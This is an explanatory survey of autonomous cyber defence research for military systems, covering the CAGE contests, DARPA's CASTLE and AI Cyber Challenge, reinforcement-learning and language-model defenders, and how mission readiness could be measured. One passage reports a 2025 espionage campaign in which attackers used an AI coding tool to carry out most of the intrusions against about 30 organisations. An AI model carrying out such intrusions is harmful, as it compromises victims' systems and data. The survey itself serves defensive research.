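# Autonomous cyber operations and cyber resilience as a research target for defence software

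## What autonomous cyber operations are and why defence researchers study them

Autonomous cyber operations are defensive or offensive actions on computer networks that software selects and executes with little or no human direction. The defensive part, called autonomous cyber defence, uses software to detect intrusions, contain them and repair the damage. Such software is usually called an agent, meaning a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it. Armed forces and their research agencies have driven much of the work since the mid-2010s, mostly on defence, but they are also interested in offensive uses. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, reported on documents that show the US military trying to deploy autonomous agents against its adversaries' computers.

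Defence researchers study autonomous cyber operations because they want military systems to keep working under attack. They also want to test whether those systems are ready, using trials that others can repeat.

Cyber resilience is the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks while the mission continues. These are the four goals of a framework that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, developed for engineers and that now forms part of a US government standard. The premise is that some attacks will get through. Ali and Fransen (2025), in *Set of ACR development guidelines*, a report for the Dutch research organisation TNO, apply this idea to software that acts alone. They define autonomous cyber resilience as a system's ability to do these four things without direct human control, in response to both cyberattacks and "unintended disruptions", and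 so to secure its mission or business objectives. In their scheme, the autonomous part is a subsystem that depends on spare hardware, access control and encryption elsewhere in the larger system, so an autonomous defender supplements rather than replaces ordinary security engineering.

Mission readiness is the demonstrated ability of a unit and its systems to perform a stated mission under stated conditions, which here include cyber attack. A unit that has patched every computer it owns does not meet this definition if it has no evidence that it could do its job with an intruder on the network. Readiness requires only the mission-essential functions to survive. These are the services without which the mission fails, such as the delivery of orders or the tracking of spare parts.

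### One intrusion in a test network

Suppose a supply depot has a dozen office computers, a mail server and a database of spare parts. An intruder gains control of one clerk's computer and starts working towards the database. To study this, researchers build a copy of the network and let programs called agents play the roles. A red agent plays the intruder, and a blue agent plays the defender. Green agents play the clerks, who log in, look up parts, send mail and occasionally trigger a false warning of an attack by doing something unusual but harmless.

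The blue agent receives alerts but cannot be certain which machines the intruder controls. At each turn it can wait, inspect a machine, remove a suspicious program, rebuild a machine from a clean copy, or disconnect it. Rebuilding the database server removes the intruder, but clerks cannot order parts until the rebuild ends. Researchers call that harm the availability cost. Waiting does no harm if the alert was false, but the depot may lose its database if the alert was real.

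The copy can be a simulation or an emulation. A simulation is an abstract model in which no real software runs. A computer may be just an entry in a table, marked clean or compromised, and whether an attack succeeds may be decided at random. Trials are quick and take little computing power. An emulation runs real operating systems and programs on virtual machines or containers that stand in for the depot's equipment, which is slower but more realistic. CybORG, a widely used research environment, offers simulation for rapid training and emulation on virtual machines for realism, as *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) describes. People in the field often call such an environment a gym, after a format for training environments that OpenAI released.

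The blue agent can learn its skill through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Suppose the agent loses one point for every turn in which the clerks cannot reach the database, and ten points for every turn in which the intruder controls it. The agent plays the same intrusion thousands of times, and each run from a fixed starting state to an end point is called an episode. After each batch of episodes, the training procedure adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes, so that the total reward tends to rise. If a rebuild makes the database unavailable for five turns, the agent loses five points. If an undisturbed intruder would control the database for ten turns, an agent that does nothing loses a hundred points when the alert is real and none when it is false. Rebuilding therefore gives the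 better expected reward when the chance of a real intrusion exceeds one in twenty. A good policy comes to act in line with this threshold through training, without anyone programming it in.

An LLM agent instead uses a large language model, a system trained beforehand on vast amounts of text, to interpret data and choose actions through software tools. In the depot, it could read the log entries, infer what had happened, use a tool to inspect the clerk's computer and decide what to repair, without having trained on that network. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the US Army's cyber institute at West Point, treats the two approaches as complementary. Reinforcement learning makes tactical choices quickly but copes badly with unfamiliar networks, while language models bring general knowledge and can reason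 about context.

### Fixed rules and autonomy

Much security software already acts without human approval. A mail filter deletes a known virus, and a login page locks an account after five wrong passwords. This is automation by fixed rules, in which a programmer decides beforehand which condition triggers which action. The depot could also use such a rule, for instance one that disconnects any machine with a serious alert. The rule would cut off an infected computer at once, but it would also cut off the parts database if a clerk triggered an alert by running an unusually large report.

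Software is autonomous when it chooses among several actions as conditions change. NATO's definition, which Ali and Fransen take from a 2015 report series, describes a system that understands higher-level intent and can choose a course of action from several alternatives. Such a system does not depend on human oversight, although it may still have it. A cyber defence system can therefore be autonomous even while a person watches it and can stop it.

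Ali and Fransen find this definition too abstract to test a system against, so they break autonomy into four capabilities: awareness of the system's own state and surroundings, decision making, adaptation, and carrying out the chosen action. Adaptation is the strictest, because it requires the system to learn from the results of its actions and change its behaviour over time. Taken literally, this would exclude an agent that learned everything in training and was then deployed with a fixed policy, however good its decisions were. Most people in the field use "autonomous" more loosely and would include such an agent.

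They also consider autonomy worthwhile only when a system must behave differently at different times and its environment varies in ways its designers cannot list in advance. Where inputs and outcomes are known, a script is enough, and an autonomous agent only makes the system harder to understand and maintain.

A 2023 joint study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Britain's Alan Turing Institute found that "autonomous cyber defense" meant markedly different things to different specialists. The study's own definition covers hardening, threat detection, response and recovery "without direct human tasking", and requires the software's actions to be safe and proportionate. The definition is limited to the defended network, so an agent that pursued an intruder into someone else's computers would be engaged in offence. The study also observed that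 most research had gone into software that detects attacks, and much less into software that responds to them.

### Why defence software is a special case

Banks and hospitals could also use a defender that works at night, but military software differs in how little anyone learns about it in peacetime. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) is a US National Academies report requested by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on how the Department of Defense could make its software more dependable and easier to change. It notes that commercial software on the internet is attacked every day, so its makers hear about failures almost immediately. A military system may run for years before it is used in combat. "Shallow" bugs, which a determined attacker would find early, can therefore remain in it until combat exposes them. In the meantime, officials often judge success by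 artificial or unrealistic measures because they have no others.

Secrecy makes this worse. The National Academies point out that compartments around sensitive programmes can keep developers from understanding requirements or testing with realistic data. They also conclude that testing alone cannot establish that software is secure, and recommend adding assurance cases, which are structured bodies of evidence for a system's security.

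The software has also started to change much faster. In *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, Guertin and Robert (2026) argue that the Pentagon can now field software-based capabilities faster than anyone can assess them. In 2024, the US Navy updated a warship's Aegis combat software while the ship was at sea. Under Replicator, a programme to buy drones in quantity, the Pentagon went from concept to contract in as little as 110 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under older procedures. Every update can break something that worked before, and because the systems depend on one another, testing one component reveals little about the whole. Schmidt and colleagues cite a Defense Science Board study which found that the gap between fielding and testing is widening, and add that the Pentagon has meanwhile made deep cuts to its office for independent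 operational testing.

Two of the three authors, Schmidt and Guertin, once directed that office, so one would expect them to defend it. Much of the paper's case rests on examples rather than a measured count of undertested systems, but the examples are concrete. One shows how hard it can be to use simulation to test more software with fewer people. The builders of the Joint Simulation Environment for the F-35 fighter underestimated the task, abandoned their first design and started again. The second attempt worked and became a model for others, but by the time it was ready the manufacturer had already built more than 1,000 aircraft. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that test automation is still immature, and that an unvalidated simulator can create false confidence.

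Autonomous agents have a second use in testing software updates. A red agent can attack the same test network in the same way before and after an update, which gives developers a comparison they could otherwise get only by hiring a team of human attackers twice. The comparison will mislead them unless the test network resembles the real one and the red agent resembles a real enemy. If both do so closely enough, developers can test a system many times under conditions similar to combat before it sees combat.

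### The speed of attack

Defenders have to keep pace with attackers. On the eve of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia launched a wave of cyber attacks with a wiper, a malicious program that deletes what a computer needs to start. According to CSET and the Turing Institute, engineers analysed the program and published a way to recognise it within hours, but it was still disabling computers in Ukraine at least a month later. The delay that mattered was between knowing about the attack and acting on it, and better detectors would not have shortened that delay.

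In the Ukrainian case, people still ran the attack. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, discovered an espionage campaign in which attackers used its coding tool, Claude Code, to run the operation. It published its account that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the attackers targeted about 30 organisations worldwide, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into some of them. Underhill (2025), in *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign*, reports that AI performed up to 90% of the intrusion activity and that investigators attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

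Dotterrer and colleagues describe the same campaign as fully automated. The figure of up to 90% suggests that people still made some of the decisions, so "largely autonomous" fits the evidence better. They also note that the model compromised several networks at once despite making errors of reasoning and method. The simultaneous compromises matter most for defenders, because they show that one small group could run many intrusions in parallel without a skilled person for each. A defence that needs a human decision at every step is limited by its number of analysts, and it will reach that limit before the attackers run out of agents.

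Dotterrer and colleagues see a basic asymmetry between offence and defence. An attacker can set up an agent with little infrastructure and tolerate its failure, while a defender has to connect the agent to live systems, check that it does no damage and get several parts of an organisation to agree. Some attacks take months to succeed, as CSET and the Turing Institute observe, and against these a careful person may be quick enough. The argument from speed therefore supports delegating particular decisions to software, but not all of them.

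### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to CASTLE

The idea of autonomous cyber operations predates today's language models. In 2016 DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, where seven machines competed without human help to find flaws in software, patch their own copies and exploit their rivals' flaws. Defense Daily's *DARPA Announces Preliminary Winner Of Automated Cyber Defense Exercise* named Mayhem, built by the team ForAllSecure, as the presumptive winner of the $2 million first prize. The machines were impressive, but they relied on automatic program analysis and could handle only the file formats and kinds of flaw that the organisers had specified, so their methods did not carry over to the mixed software of a real network. DARPA returned to the subject with its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, and arranged for the systems of all its seven finalists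 to become open source. Both contests dealt with flaws in code, which is a different task from defending a working network with users and alerts that are only partly understood.

NATO took up that job in the same year as the first contest, through its research group on intelligent autonomous agents, IST-152. The group assumed that enemy malware would get into military networks. Its main product, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018), is a blueprint for agents that would live on those networks, watch them in secret, and destroy or degrade any enemy software they found. The group expected the agents to work mostly alone, because human experts would always be scarce on a battlefield. A companion paper, *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018), added that an agent should be able to act without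 a trigger from a person or another program, and that it should not deceive its operators. This was design work, and Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, written at the US Army Research Laboratory, predicted that such agents would become the primary cyber fighters of the future but said that the AI of the day could not support them.

After reinforcement learning succeeded in video games and Go, researchers began to build training environments, known as gyms, for network defence. One of these, CybORG, was used for a series of public competitions called the CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges, which gave research groups a common problem on which to compare their defenders. In the first round, the task was to protect one small network. By the fourth, it was to protect an enterprise-scale network, with five defending ("blue") agents each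 guarding a segment.

In Britain, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) backed similar work under its Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes the aim of this research as building military platforms that defend and repair themselves. The research has produced simulators as well as agents. In September 2024, Dstl, DARPA and the Canadian defence ministry formally agreed to collaborate on AI and cyber security. DARPA (2024) presented the agreement as a way for allies to pool results and money.

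The three countries were already working together on CASTLE (Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments) when they signed, according to ITPro's *UK, US, and Canadian defense agencies team up to drive cybersecurity research*. Of all these programmes, CASTLE is the most closely connected to readiness. DARPA (2022) announced it in October 2022, arguing that organisations scan for weaknesses too rarely and that security assessments are expensive and often produce nothing defenders can act on. CASTLE was to produce a toolkit that sets up realistic networks and uses reinforcement learning to train agents to defend them against advanced persistent threats, which are skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time. MeriTalk's *DARPA Seeks to Harness AI for Automated Cyber Assessments* lists three strands of work planned over four years: building the networks automatically,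 learning defensive actions that keep operations going, and listing the paths an attacker might take.

DARPA wanted assessments that are "automated, repeatable, and measurable". In practice, that would mean a test that runs without a team of specialists, can be repeated by anyone under the same conditions, and produces a numerical result. On the programme's public page, *CASTLE*, DARPA also promises to release datasets from the toolkit as benchmarks that could be used after the programme ends. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, summarised the project for the Pentagon's testers in a notice, *CASTLE* (2023).

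The public results of CASTLE have been modest so far. *DARPA CASTLE*, an account by Vardhan, a participating researcher, describes a four-year grant of $6.89 million led by Vanderbilt University. The work includes RAMPART, a project on reinforcement learning for defence in realistic networks, with a paper in 2024. A second paper, from 2025, presents a testbed for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. DARPA does not appear to have published the toolkit, the benchmark datasets or any results for the programme as a whole by December 2026, so outsiders cannot yet use CASTLE to check anyone's readiness. DARPA may have passed these materials to military users without an announcement, and a four-year grant that began in 2023 would run into 2027, so it is too early to call the programme a failure.

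Armed forces are already adopting AI agents for cyber defence. In 2023, CSET and the Turing Institute found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use anywhere. By October 2026, US Army Cyber Command had planned an entire network protection team of AI agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). The command trains the agents under human supervision in a sandbox, an isolated test area, and has gradually let them into the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. Through a separate effort, Project Griffin, the Army is seeking agents that read its network sensors, tell real threats from false alerts and take defensive action automatically. *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (SC Media, 2026) lists a master kill switch and an undo function among the requirements. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced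 cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed their own agents in a November exercise, with help from OpenAI.

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said in August 2026 that people were still responsible for all risk. The command had not "turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf", he said, according to DefenseScoop.

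## Choosing which tasks to delegate and what kind of agent to use

The risk an agent poses depends on its task. A mistake by an agent that only reads logs can waste an analyst's time, but if the agent can rebuild servers, a mistake can stop a unit's supplies. An armed force therefore has to decide task by task whether to delegate, and an agent design that suits one task may be poor at another.

Network defence breaks down into roughly seven tasks. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Oesch and colleagues to give each agent a single stage of defence, or a narrow part of one. Each agent then has fewer actions to choose from and is simpler to train, and the division matches how security teams already work.

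| Task | What the agent needs to see | What it may change | How fast it must act | Whether the action can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Device settings, a network map, and which connections users need | Firewall rules, settings, user rights | Days or weeks, before an attack | Usually, by loading the old settings |
| Finding and patching flaws | Source code or programs, and tests for them | The code itself | Days, or hours once attackers know the flaw | Yes, by reinstalling the old version, but the flaw comes back |
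| Detection | Logs, network traffic, running programs | Only the list of alerts | Seconds to minutes | Nothing to undo |
| Investigation | Alerts, and the files and memory of suspect machines | Very little | Minutes to hours | Nothing to undo, unless the search overwrites evidence |
| Containment | Which machines the intruder holds, and who depends on them | Connections, accounts, running programs | Seconds to minutes | The connection comes back quickly, but lost work may not |
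| Recovery | A clean copy of the machine, and how old it is | Whole machines | Minutes to hours | Often not, because a rebuild erases recent data and evidence |
| Deception | Which services real users need | Adds decoy services | Before or during an attack | Yes, by removing the decoy |

Detection and investigation are the easiest tasks to delegate, because the agent mostly reads data. A bad detector still does harm indirectly, since every later decision relies on its alerts. Using decoys to deceive intruders is nearly as safe. In TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, a contest run by a defence research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, ordinary users never touch a decoy, so any contact with one is a sure sign of an intruder. Hardening and patching change working systems, but the agent usually has time to test the change on a copy first.

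Containment and recovery are hard to delegate because the agent has to act on incomplete information and its actions immediately interrupt service for users. In CAGE 4, blocking traffic takes one turn, inspecting a machine takes two, removing malware takes three and rebuilding the machine takes five. An agent cannot cancel an action once it has started. The attacker needs four turns to break into another machine, so a defender that spends five turns inspecting a machine and then removing the malware may finish after the attacker has already spread.

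### A laptop and a logistics server

Suppose the alert concerns an officer's laptop. Isolating it stops one person's work, and an analyst who finds that the alert was false can reconnect it in a minute. Shutting down the server that tracks spare parts stops everyone who orders, issues or transports them. Technicians can restart the server, but by then parts may have missed their flights. The server may also have accepted orders that exist nowhere else. An agent deciding whether to shut it down needs to know who is using it and for what, and security alerts don't contain that information.

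The penalties in CAGE 4 give a rough measure of the difference. While one of its military missions is running, the defenders lose 1 point each time a user at headquarters tries to work and cannot, and 10 points each time this happens in the zone that supports the mission. They lose 3 points for sabotage by an intruder at headquarters and 10 for sabotage in the mission zone. If a user tries to work on every turn of a five-turn rebuild, the defenders therefore lose 5 points at headquarters or 50 in the mission zone.

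Suppose an intruder, left alone, would carry out ten acts of sabotage. At headquarters the defender would lose 30 points, so rebuilding the machine is worthwhile when the chance of a real intrusion exceeds one in six. In the mission zone the defender would lose 100 points, and the agent should be more than 50% sure of an intrusion before rebuilding. But if the agent rebuilds the same machine before the mission starts, the defender loses at most 5 points and can still prevent a loss of 100, so a one-in-twenty chance of intrusion is enough. The agent must therefore be able to see the mission's timetable, because the right decision depends on both the machine and the timing. Differences like these also help commanders decide which actions need a person's approval.

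### Written playbooks

A playbook is a set of fixed rules for responding to alerts. Suppose the playbook software receives an alert that a clerk's computer at the depot has run a known password-stealing program. It matches the alert to a rule, checks that the computer is not on a list of protected servers, disconnects it, locks the clerk's account and opens a ticket for an analyst. This takes seconds. The same alert always produces the same response, so an auditor can check the rules before anyone switches them on.

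Of the four main designs, only playbooks have a long record of ordinary use. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) note in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, an audit of the contest, that companies already use playbooks to isolate and rebuild machines without human involvement. The three researchers know of no defender in production that learned its responses through reinforcement learning.

Like any fixed rule, a playbook acts on false alerts and does nothing about an attack its writers did not foresee. Somebody also has to keep it up to date. Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) point out in *COHORT* that even commercial products with AI assistance choose from a maintained set of playbooks and do not devise new defences.

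### Reinforcement learning

CAGE Challenge 2, which opened in April 2022, is the simplest well-studied example of reinforcement learning in network defence. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes its network as 13 machines in three parts, one for users, one for enterprise servers and one for operations. The attacker starts among the user machines and must go through the enterprise servers to reach a target in the operational part.

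On each turn, the defending agent receives 52 bits, four for each machine, which summarise recent activity and signs of compromise. Its policy is a neural network that turns these bits into a probability for every action. Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) count 145 actions in *Ask the Expert*, because most actions have a separate version for each machine. The agent picks one, such as rebuilding a particular server, and the simulator returns the next 52 bits. Each decision takes a tiny fraction of a second because the agent does not look anything up or reason in words.

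The organisers tested each entry against three scripted opponents. One headed straight for the target using partial knowledge of the network, one explored each part of the network before moving on, and one did nothing. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), each opponent played games of 30, 50 and 100 turns, and the final score was the sum of all rewards. The organisers' own learned defender used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training method that limits how far each update can change the policy. This defender clearly beat a fixed rule that only rebuilt machines.

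Hierarchical learners did better still. A hierarchical agent has a controller that chooses which of several specialised policies defends the network. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the design that won the first CAGE challenge, with one specialist trained against each attacking strategy. A team from Cardiff used the same idea in CAGE 2. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) lists the team's entry as one of the top two, alongside an ensemble of many PPO policies trained against different attackers.

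The hierarchical agent has the advantage because it can recognise the attacker from its first moves and then use the specialist policy for that attacker. If the attacker is heading straight for the operational server, the defender can concentrate on the few machines along the way, whereas a wandering attacker may turn up anywhere. A single policy has to compromise between the two cases. The hierarchical approach works well when there are only two behaviours to tell apart and the designers know both beforehand, as in CAGE 2. Against an unfamiliar attacker, the controller may have no suitable specialist to choose.

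### From one defender to a team

The third challenge moved to a network of drones, and the fourth, CAGE 4, returned to an enterprise network. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues designed CAGE 4 because single learning agents scale badly to large networks (*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, 2025). Its seven defended zones can contain up to 112 machines in total, and a single agent defending them all would have to choose from more than 400 possible actions every turn.

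TTCP therefore split the job among five agents. Four guard one zone each in two deployed military networks, and the fifth guards the three zones of a headquarters. A contractor's network has no defender, and the attacker always keeps a foothold there, so the team can never remove the attacker completely. The number of machines and services changes from one episode to the next. During a mission, the zone that supports it disconnects from the rest.

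In each decision cycle, an agent receives alerts from its own zone and eight-bit messages from its teammates. Eight bits are enough to signal that a neighbour has a serious infection but not to describe it. The agent then chooses an action for its own machines, and the simulator carries out the actions of all five agents, the attackers and the users. The main difficulty in training such a team is that its agents share one score. An agent may lose points for a teammate's mistake, and the score alone does not show which agent made it.

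The official test runs 100 episodes of 500 turns against a scripted attacker and reports the mean score. All scores are negative because the defenders can only lose points.

| Defender | How it chooses actions | Mean score | What limits the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winner, 2024 | Code not released | −113.81 | Outsiders cannot rerun it |
| Runner-up, 2024 | Code not released | −118.46 | Outsiders cannot rerun it |
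| H-MARL Expert | A fixed controller chooses among learned policies | −129.53 | Published after the contest |
| HC-MARL, 2026 | Learned policies on two levels | −131.6 | Used seven defenders instead of five |
| ACDZero, 2026 | A policy trained with the help of look-ahead search | −150.03 | Baseline score taken from the contest's leaderboard |
| KEEP, fifth in 2024 | A learned policy that represents the network as a graph | −193.68 | Released, so others can rerun it |

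The contest's best entry lost an average of less than a quarter of a point per turn. The 2024 results remain the best in the table. Rice and colleagues point out that researchers compare new agents with KEEP and H-MARL Expert because those two are available, although other entries scored better. They reran both and got −191.34 and −131.34, close to the published figures. They also found that random variation between evaluations was larger than the gap between the winner and the runner-up, so the order of the top two is weak evidence of which is better.

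The strongest lesson from these scores is that an agent's performance depends on how its input represents the network. *ACDZero* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a PPO agent with a fixed list of machines as its input scored −597.28. In such a list, slot seven may hold a mail server in one episode and a laptop in the next. KEEP and ACDZero represent the network as a graph, with machines as points and their connections as lines, so what the agent learns about mail servers applies wherever one appears.

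ACDZero also plans ahead during training. Before each move, it simulates 16 continuations with a learned model of the network and records which moves looked best. It then trains a fast policy to imitate those choices, and this policy can later run without the search. Li and colleagues credit the search for the improvement over KEEP. The size of that improvement is uncertain because Rice and colleagues found unexplained figures in the comparison. The spread that *ACDZero* reports for KEEP is about a third of what Rice and colleagues measured, and the version of ACDZero without search has exactly the same score and spread as KEEP.

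Learned defenders also make many unnecessary repairs. Rice and colleagues recorded the true state of the network and found that KEEP rebuilt about 77 machines per 500-turn episode, of which only 45.6% held an intruder. A randomly chosen machine would have been infected 18.9% of the time, so KEEP did better than chance, but it still made about 42 needless rebuilds per episode. On a measure that also counts removals of suspicious programs, about 75% of H-MARL Expert's repairs were justified, compared with 33% of KEEP's. The simulator deducts a point for each rebuild, and these deductions account for about four-fifths of the gap between the two agents' scores. On a real network, a rebuild could disrupt users far more than a one-point penalty reflects, so the reward has to reflect what users lose.

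Training is also unreliable. Rice and colleagues repaired several defects in KEEP's training program and used it to train three new defenders, which differed only in their random starting points and scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. If an organisation trains a defender once and gets a poor one, the cause may therefore be bad luck rather than a bad method. A neural network also outputs its choices without reasons. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* describes British work that tries to make those choices easier to follow by giving the agent a small set of actions that people can interpret.

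### LLM agents

In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) built the first team of LLM agents for CAGE 4. On each turn, a program converts the simulator's output into plain text that covers the mission phase, the agent's last action and whether it worked, messages from teammates, and suspicious events. A standing instruction describes the model as a cybersecurity expert and explains the available actions. The model replies with one action and a reason for it. If the program cannot interpret the reply, the agent does nothing that turn.

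The language models did badly. A team using GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, averaged −2,547 against a range of attackers, while a team of KEEP agents, which Castro and colleagues had retrained with their own message format, averaged −493. Against an attacker that concentrated on sabotage, the language models did worse than no defence.

In their written reasons, the agents sometimes attributed a message to the wrong teammate or changed the meaning of an action. The best-performing model, o3-mini, tended to set up decoys rather than rebuild machines, even though a decoy does nothing about an intruder already inside. Castro and colleagues suspect their instructions led to this, because they had warned the model that rebuilding disrupts users. They also didn't tell the model how the contest would be scored, because they wanted it to behave as it would on a real network.

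Each of these results comes from only two episodes, and the models are now far behind the best available, so the score is weak evidence of how a current model would perform. The language-model team took about 104 times as long as the learned one, which is a serious obstacle to running thousands of simulated trials. But it still took less than ten seconds per turn for all five agents. A few seconds of reasoning would often be acceptable on a real network, where rebuilding a server takes many minutes.

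In 2026, Frydman and colleagues got a stronger result on a different task, using language models to harden a network against an attack that had already happened. One agent suggests a defence, such as a new firewall rule. Another writes the commands for the firewall, switch or router, and a critic checks them and sends back any that contain mistakes. The system then applies the commands to an emulated network that runs the manufacturers' real software, and repeats the original attack to see whether it gets less far. It also checks that machines can still reach each other and the internet.

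Across 1,782 attempts, 46.7% of the defences hindered the attack and kept the network connected. A single agent with the same model and tools succeeded 10.7% of the time. Dividing the work into roles accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement, and the critic accounted for the rest. This supports Oesch's argument for narrow agents, although the roles here were steps in one task.

More than half of the attempts still failed. The connectivity check was only a test signal between local machines and a request to a website, so a rule that blocked the depot's parts database could have passed. Frydman and colleagues also held the attacker's behaviour fixed, whereas a real attacker might find a way around the new rule. They leave it to people to install the successful defences on a live network, which is reasonable for hardening because there is usually time for a person to review them.

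### Hybrids

Designers can combine these methods so that one makes up for another's faults. H-MARL Expert has learned policies for tasks such as investigation and recovery, but rules written by experts decide which policy acts. A version with a learned controller scored −181.62, about 52 points worse. HC-MARL depends even more on written rules. Its agents may choose only actions that fit the signs of compromise they have seen, and Rice and colleagues report that this filter adds 242 points, more than HC-MARL's entire lead over its rivals. Much of the apparent success of learning in CAGE 4 therefore comes from expert knowledge that people built in.

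A language model can also be used only to help with training. Martinez and colleagues describe a system in which a PPO agent practises on the small networks of the first two CAGE challenges. Every ten rounds, the program sends a language model a summary of recent moments when an infection was spreading and prompts it to recommend an action for each machine. If the agent later chooses a recommended action in a similar moment, it gets a small bonus added to its normal reward. The language model never acts on the network, and the finished defender runs without it.

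The main gain was in learning speed. In CAGE 2, against the attacker that heads straight for its target, the guided agent scored −61.3 after 100,000 practice steps, compared with −89.7 for ordinary PPO. After 300,000 steps the scores were −17.9 and −21.5, and against the wandering attacker they were −28.6 and −30.4. Faster learning is useful where practice takes a lot of time or computing power, as it does in emulation. The language model may not account for all of the gain, because the program also uses a written rule that rewards rebuilding any newly infected machine the model did not mention.

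The reverse arrangement uses a language model to direct scripted tools. Teams in the AICA Challenge, a contest hosted by Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, had to build a defender that used machine learning, finished at least three scenarios and performed nearly as well as the organisers' hand-written agent. Only one team succeeded, with an agent that kept the hand-written code for exploring the network and used language models to make the decisions. The goal was modest, so this result suggests that much of the difficulty lies in getting any agent to work reliably.

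The parts of a hybrid agent can interfere with each other. Rice and colleagues added a simple supervisor to KEEP and H-MARL Expert that could see which machines the intruder actually controlled and ordered the agents to rebuild them. Under a harsher attacker than the standard one, KEEP carried out only 60.5% of these orders and H-MARL Expert 35.8%. The agents were often busy with an earlier action, and the simulator discards orders sent to a busy agent without reporting an error. When the supervisor waited until an agent was free, the scores improved by about 25 and 28 points even against the standard attacker. The same problem could arise on a real network if a playbook, a learned agent and an analyst all sent commands to one machine.

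For containment, the evidence favours a hybrid in which written rules limit what the software may do and a learned policy quickly chooses actions within those limits. Language models are better suited to investigation and hardening, where unfamiliar situations are common and there is time to check the answer. This judgement is based on results from simulators and small emulated networks. The comparison could change quickly, because the published CAGE 4 test of language models used weak models.

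### Automated repair and the AI Cyber Challenge

Automation has advanced further in finding and patching flaws than in any other task that changes a system, largely because software can check much of the work. A typical tool feeds a program unusual inputs until one makes it crash, which proves that a flaw exists. A language model then reads the code and writes a correction. The tool rebuilds the program, tries the same input again and runs the program's normal tests. If the program still crashes or fails a test, the model can try again. A containment agent cannot test and retry in this way, because it cannot replay the intrusion to see whether disconnecting a server was right.

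DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested this approach on widely used open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. In the August 2025 final, the seven finalists' systems worked without human help on 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA, they found 54 of the planted flaws between them, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. Team Atlanta, a group led by researchers from Georgia Tech, won the $4 million first prize.

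At that price, an armed force could check its software after every update instead of once a year. The language models in those systems are more than a year old, so the results are better read as a minimum for what is possible now. But a patch that passes its tests can still be wrong, because tests cover only what their writers thought to check. The contest also gave its systems the source code, which armed forces often do not have for equipment they buy.

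DARPA set aside a further $1.4 million after the final for teams that got their tools into software used by critical infrastructure. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, released a version of its system that runs on an ordinary laptop, so small software projects can try it. Installing a patch is a separate decision from writing one. An online project can release a patch the same day, but a ship's crew may have to wait to install one until the ship can do without the system for an hour.

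## Turning mission readiness into something that can be measured

Mission readiness has no ready-made test, unlike a patch, which is fairly easy to check because the program either still crashes or it doesn't. Before anyone can test whether a supply depot would keep working with an intruder on its network, someone has to specify what work the depot does, how much of it must continue, and what kind of intruder to expect.

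### From the mission to the machines

The planners first state the mission plainly, including how long it will last. The depot's mission might be to supply three battalions with spare parts for the next 12 hours. They then list the mission-essential functions, which here are receiving orders, issuing parts and booking transport. Payroll also runs on the depot's network, but they leave it off the list because the depot could lose it for 12 hours and still complete the mission.

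Next, someone follows a single order through the depot and notes every machine and service it touches. This can reveal dependencies that nobody had thought important. The clerks may know they need the parts database, but they also need the login server to open it. The table uses invented figures to show what the result might look like.

| Function | What it depends on | What the test measures | Minimum level |
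|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving orders | Mail server, login server, one office computer | Share of orders that reach a clerk within 15 minutes | 90% |
| Issuing parts | Parts database, login server, three office computers | Correct parts requests completed per hour, normally 40 | 20 per hour at every moment |
| Booking transport | Link to the transport unit, login server | Time to confirm a booking | One hour |

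The login server appears in every row, so an attack on it would threaten the whole mission. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the latest from the Pentagon's operational test office, describes the same problem on a much larger scale. As the armed forces move to cloud computing, they concentrate the cyber risks of several missions on shared infrastructure.

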